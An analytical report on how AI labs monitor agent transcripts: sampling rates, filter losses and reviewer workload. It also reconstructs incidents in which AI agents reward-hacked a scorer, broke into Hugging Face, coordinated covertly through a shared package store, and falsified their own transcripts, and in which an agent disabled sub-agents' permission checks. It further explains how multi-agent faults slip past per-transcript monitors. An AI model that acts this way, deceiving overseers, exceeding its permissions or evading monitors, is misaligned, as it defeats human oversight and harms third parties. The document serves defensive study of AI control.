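A monitor with 90% recall that reads 25% of the traffic catches at most 22.5% of isolated events (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225). Raising its recall to 99% would increase that figure only to about 25%, while reading twice as much traffic with the original monitor would increase it to 45%.

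The 22% isn't the recall of Anthropic's whole system, because the second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. For an output that the first monitor always reads, suppose the first monitor catches 60% of bad events and the second catches 22.5% of the rest. Together they would catch 69%. An event can also appear again in the prompts for later steps, which gives the second monitor more chances to read it. According to rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach the second monitor at some point.

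The lower figure matters most for faults that look harmless without their context. In the invented billing run, the first monitor might classify the edit at step 287 as ordinary maintenance unless the agent's reasoning mentioned the failed tests. The second monitor would be more likely to see the failed tests, but it might not read step 287.

Running the monitor repeatedly helps a lot when its misses come mainly from random sampling, as the last column of the table shows, but much less when it consistently misses certain behavior.

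rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. This can be true only of incidents in Anthropic's own tests, because UK AISI ran the other tests itself. If Anthropic independently sampled each of the agent's 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 incident at that rate, the monitor would have read about four of them on average, with a 98% chance of reading at least one.

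But when Anthropic replayed the run, the offline monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions if it could see the agent's reasoning, compared with half if it couldn't. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance of at least one flag would have been about 4% with the reasoning and about 85% without it. In a long run with many bad actions, a low sampling rate can therefore matter less than whether the agent's explanation keeps the monitor from flagging them.

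### From thousands of flags to 50 transcripts

A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and uses a hierarchical summarization tool to show researchers the most worrying actions. The researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate any that need it. Anthropic's routine monitoring therefore combines both methods, flagging first and then summarizing to help people choose what to read.

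According to Mowshowitz, the second-stage filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185 in tests, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. If a monitor catches 22.5% of isolated events and the second stage drops half of those, only about 11% of the events reach the reviewers.

Even so, the filter may be worth having. Suppose the first stage produces 9,250 false flags and 10 real ones in a week. Reviewers who read 50 flagged transcripts a week at random would find a real case about once every 18 weeks. If the second stage leaves 50 false flags and five real ones, the same reviewers would find between four and five real cases a week on average.

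This works only if the filter's mistakes are fairly random. Mowshowitz worries that they may follow a pattern, or that an agent could learn to trick the filter. For example, if the second stage always dismisses loosened tests as routine maintenance, reviewers will never see one, however many transcripts they read.

### Reviewers' time and alert overload

Reviewing 50 transcripts at 40 minutes each takes about 33 hours, close to one person's working week. At the two hours each that TRAIL's annotators took, including verification, they would take 100 hours. Reviewers must also understand AI research, because they have to judge whether an odd action made sense for the project.

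The amount to review is likely to grow. Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If Anthropic read all of the traffic it now samples at 25%, that source would produce roughly four times as many flags. Without more reviewers, the extra flags would help only if the second stage ranked them well.

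The burnout that Srikumar and Nguyen report among computer security staff is a reason for caution about asking the same people to read faster. But their figure doesn't measure how many real intrusions those people miss, so it is only indirect evidence that tired reviewers would overlook sabotage.

Reading faster can still be the right choice. Suppose 200 flagged transcripts contain five real cases, and a reviewer has 33 hours. At 40 minutes each, the reviewer gets through 50 transcripts and recognises 90% of the real cases among them. At 10 minutes each, the reviewer gets through all 200 but recognises only half of the real cases.

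| How the real cases are spread | Found at 40 minutes each | Found at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the 200 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Four of the five are in the top 50 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Careful reading works better only if the monitor ranks most of the real cases near the top. These recognition rates are invented, and accuracy may fall at different rates for a security team and a group of AI researchers. An analyst might check an unusual login in a few minutes, while a suspicious change to an experiment may require reading the surrounding code.

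Anthropic's reviewers have only about 50 transcripts a week to review, so they probably don't face as many alerts as security staff do. The second stage handles the large volume of alerts instead.

Adding made-up attacks to the weekly transcripts would show how often reviewers recognise a real problem, and might keep them alert when genuine cases are rare. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of such attacks that reaches human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. When GovAI made these recommendations, Anthropic had published only how often its monitors flagged the attacks. In August, Anthropic disclosed the losses at the second stage, which provide part of the missing information.

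### What outside testers found

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around the monitoring. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first found that reassuring, then changed his mind because it means Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

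The test may also have covered only part of the monitoring system. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to make clear that testers, probably in the same exercise, had attacked one key component and not the full system. METR had already written, in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, that the conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident. That review concerned the older Claude Opus 4.

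Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover some agent use and that a sufficiently aware model could predict these gaps. It also acknowledges that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. It withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of training data. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these problems. That is mildly encouraging, but a model planning to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

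Mowshowitz recommends giving every output some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. The 0.02% sample comes close to this, but it isn't consistent. At that rate, an isolated event has only a one in 5,000 chance of being read.

### Runs without a record

Sampling can't help when nobody keeps the transcript. In one case that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. People found out about the problem because one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs.

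Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Without one, the run could not have been summarized or flagged. Anthropic says it has since expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The July sampling rates may therefore understate its current coverage.

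Other records can help when a transcript is missing. After the cybersecurity incidents, the office of US Representative Casar sent Anthropic a letter asking whether it had collected network logs from its test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A network log could show that an agent had contacted an outside computer even if no monitor had read its transcript.

A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges in that period. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached human review, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the stored conversations, checked 62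 flagged ones that weren't part of deliberate testing, and found no concerning misuse.

When a monitor produces no flags, reviewers may not be able to tell whether it is broken or there was nothing to flag. The blog post suggests regularly sending known violations through each monitor. If Anthropic had done this every day and checked that each test produced a flag, it could have noticed the missing flags within a day instead of after eleven months.

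## OpenAI's agents and the reconstruction of what they did

Anthropic's contractor monitor produced no flags for eleven months and nobody noticed. OpenAI did get alerts in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff investigated the alerts, but the people in charge of responding didn't realise that the agents were working together.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, for which OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all shared a store of software packages, and some found a way to leave messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and that about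 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They wanted to trick the program that scored the test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. This was reward hacking, but the evidence for it was spread over hundreds of transcripts.

### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

In a technical report published on the same day as METR's, OpenAI describes four occasions on which staff noticed something wrong.

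| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package store, which had failed under heavy use by agents | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
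| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Stopped the test and, a day later, connected the agents with the attack |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so three of the four came before it. None was a false alarm, and on 27 June the responders found the message board. But OpenAI reports that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response.

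The alerts from 27 June onwards came from tools that watch computer systems. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had mainly used them on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

### What one transcript leaves out

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs. Others left scripts to report on the scoring after their own runs ended. They gained nothing from this, but agents still running could use the results.

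A neutral summary of such a run might accurately report that the agent tried a change to its environment, lost access to its target and failed the task. A reviewer would probably file the run with the other failures. A monitor that scores single steps might flag the damaging change as a blunder. To find the reason for the change, a reviewer would have to read the request from another agent, and to find the benefit, the transcripts of the agents that read the result.

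Two agents could hide the fault in the invented billing run in the same way. Suppose one agent raises the permitted error in a settings file that both agents use, and the other runs the invoice test, which passes. The edit and the test would be in separate transcripts, with no failed test in either, so a monitor that reads them separately would have little reason to flag either one. Their summaries might be "updated the settings" and "all tests pass". Combining the summaries in layers, as Anthropic does to find harm visible only in aggregate, would help only if both summaries named the settings file.

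OpenAI's agents were much less discreet than this. When one of them discovered the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" A monitor that read that sentence should have flagged it. A single transcript was a poor guide to how many agents were involved and who was organizing them. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work that could be traced back to it, sometimes through other agents.

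The likely cause of the trouble, tasks that no model had ever solved, also becomes clear only from counts across runs. These were 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, or 22%, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A reviewer of any one run would have seen only an agent struggling with a hard problem.

### Finding one agent and finding the group

Detecting a problem requires reading far fewer transcripts than working out what happened. Suppose OpenAI had run a monitor on a random 1% of its transcripts, and that the monitor recognised only one in ten of the participating agents whose transcripts it read. With 1,200 agents taking part, the monitor would still have had about a 70% chance of flagging at least one, assuming independent errors.

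However, an investigator needs both the writer's and the reader's transcripts to follow a message between them. A 1% sample of transcripts would include both for only one pair in 10,000. If each of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files had one reader, the investigator could follow about six of them.

METR's investigators faced a milder form of this problem. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later collected about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced only 25% of them to agents in that set. The true share is probably slightly higher, but the search had still missed the agents that wrote most of these messages.

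Because of the gaps, the investigators misunderstood some of what had happened and missed other parts. They thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some joint project until they learned from the fuller collection that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main organizers. They also hadn't known that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The search found 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. Searching for this shared location worked better than searching for suspicious acts because it also found the helpers.

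To test whether the new collection was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent try to find who wrote them. The agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. The transcripts also have gaps, mostly because an agent's computer was reset or the record ended early. METR therefore estimates that they contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

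This check is unusually good because sampling from an independent record of events could reveal that transcripts are missing from the review. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access missed an incident because nobody had included the relevant transcripts. OpenAI's investigators had an independent record in the message board, but most reviewers would have to use something like network logs.

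### What people read and what models read

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, three people reading ten hours a day for six days would read about 3.6 million tokens in total, which may be less than one transcript.

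They therefore had models do most of the reading and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although they spent some of the credits on the message board. The table shows how METR divided the work.

| Task | Method | Check or known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding kinds of behaviour in transcripts | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in twelve separate sweeps | Other AI agents reviewed the results; people read selected passages |
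| Sorting board entries by type, such as files or questions | Fixed text patterns | About 7% of entries remained unsorted |
| Sorting messages by project | GPT-5.6 Terra, using notes by other AI agents | The investigators merged two categories that it confused |
| Working out when each action happened | A script that estimated times from clues in the transcript | They compared its estimates with known times, including 20 exact ones from OpenAI |

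Each sweep searched for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, opened some of the transcripts and wrote a report. The method therefore used flags to choose the material and summaries to explain it, and people read extracts at the end.

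The summaries soon became too long as well. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators had little time to read the final analysis. One of those sweeps covered attempts to evade security checks.

They also caught serious mistakes by AI agents. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results, which were found only in follow-up work. The results also depended on how a question was worded. In the final sweep, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions had put the figure at about 50%.

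METR expects that its account contains other errors, and is less confident in it than it would be for an incident that people could review by hand. The main figures are probably more reliable than the anecdotes. The count of messages comes from a direct record, and an error of 50 in the number of attackers would change little. For some anecdotes, the investigators couldn't read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

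### When the reviewer sides with the agents

In one of those anecdotes, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the episode, it said the first account might even have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

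METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A summarizer of the Mythos 5 run might have done the same. In the Hugging Face case, the second reader did no better, because it treated the other agents' approval as permission from a person.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The rest were copies of an internal research model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Repeating a few sweeps with another developer's model would have helped check for both problems, though two models can share a bias.

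People also influenced the account. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

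At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. The agents had found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found only small and obvious tests of this, such as a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST", and it can't rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts METR received, unless those transcripts came from a different log. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

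Falsified results could mislead every method of review that relies on the transcript. A ledger written only from tool calls and results might have kept out Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, but it would record a false result as fact. In this case the agents' reasoning was better evidence, because they discussed the tampering openly. Apparently they wanted to fool an automated scorer and didn't expect it to read their reasoning. The steps that set up the tampering also remained visible in the transcript, so a monitor could flag them even if it accepted everything after them as real.

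The investigators could not determine why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether the group would otherwise have found a way to cheat the scoring. They also could not question the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

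### OpenAI's review of its stored runs

After the incident, OpenAI did its own, much broader review, searching the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and test runs for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply even though the overall rate stayed about the same.

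The review also found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the intended tools didn't work, and that this probing became more common. That trend gives a better idea of what the training was teaching the agents than a single run does, because someone who read only one run might have admired the agent's persistence.

OpenAI doesn't disclose which model reviewed the transcripts, how people checked its labels or how often it was wrong. OpenAI says only that hindsight helped it improve recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The direction of the trends is credible if the reviewing model's errors stayed constant over the training run, but there would also be a rise if agents wrote more openly about their misconduct later in the run.

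### Monitoring sequences of activity

OpenAI has since extended its monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every use of a model with access to tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool actions and "sequences of activity" for signs of problems such as cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around security. Examining sequences should help catch faults that don't show in any single step. But OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitors build a sequence, or whether one can include steps by several agents. If each sequence covers only one agent's run, the monitors would still miss the two-agent version of the billing fault.

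OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board. But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already knew about, and it has not published their detection or false-alarm rates.

An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. The new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitors. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

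This makes the false-alarm rate matter a lot. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless runs a day and the monitor pages someone for 0.1% of them. That would be 100 false pages a day, or 50 hours of work if each takes the full half hour. At 0.01%, the work would take five hours, which one person could manage.

Hundreds of agents doing the same thing would also set off hundreds of alerts. A reviewer who read them one at a time might see only agents cheating on a test, which is common, and conclude that none of the alerts was urgent. Grouping the alerts by the place the agents shared would show that they were one event. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorized coordination across agents and runs as a reason to escalate, but it hasn't described how it will recognise that two alerts come from the same event.
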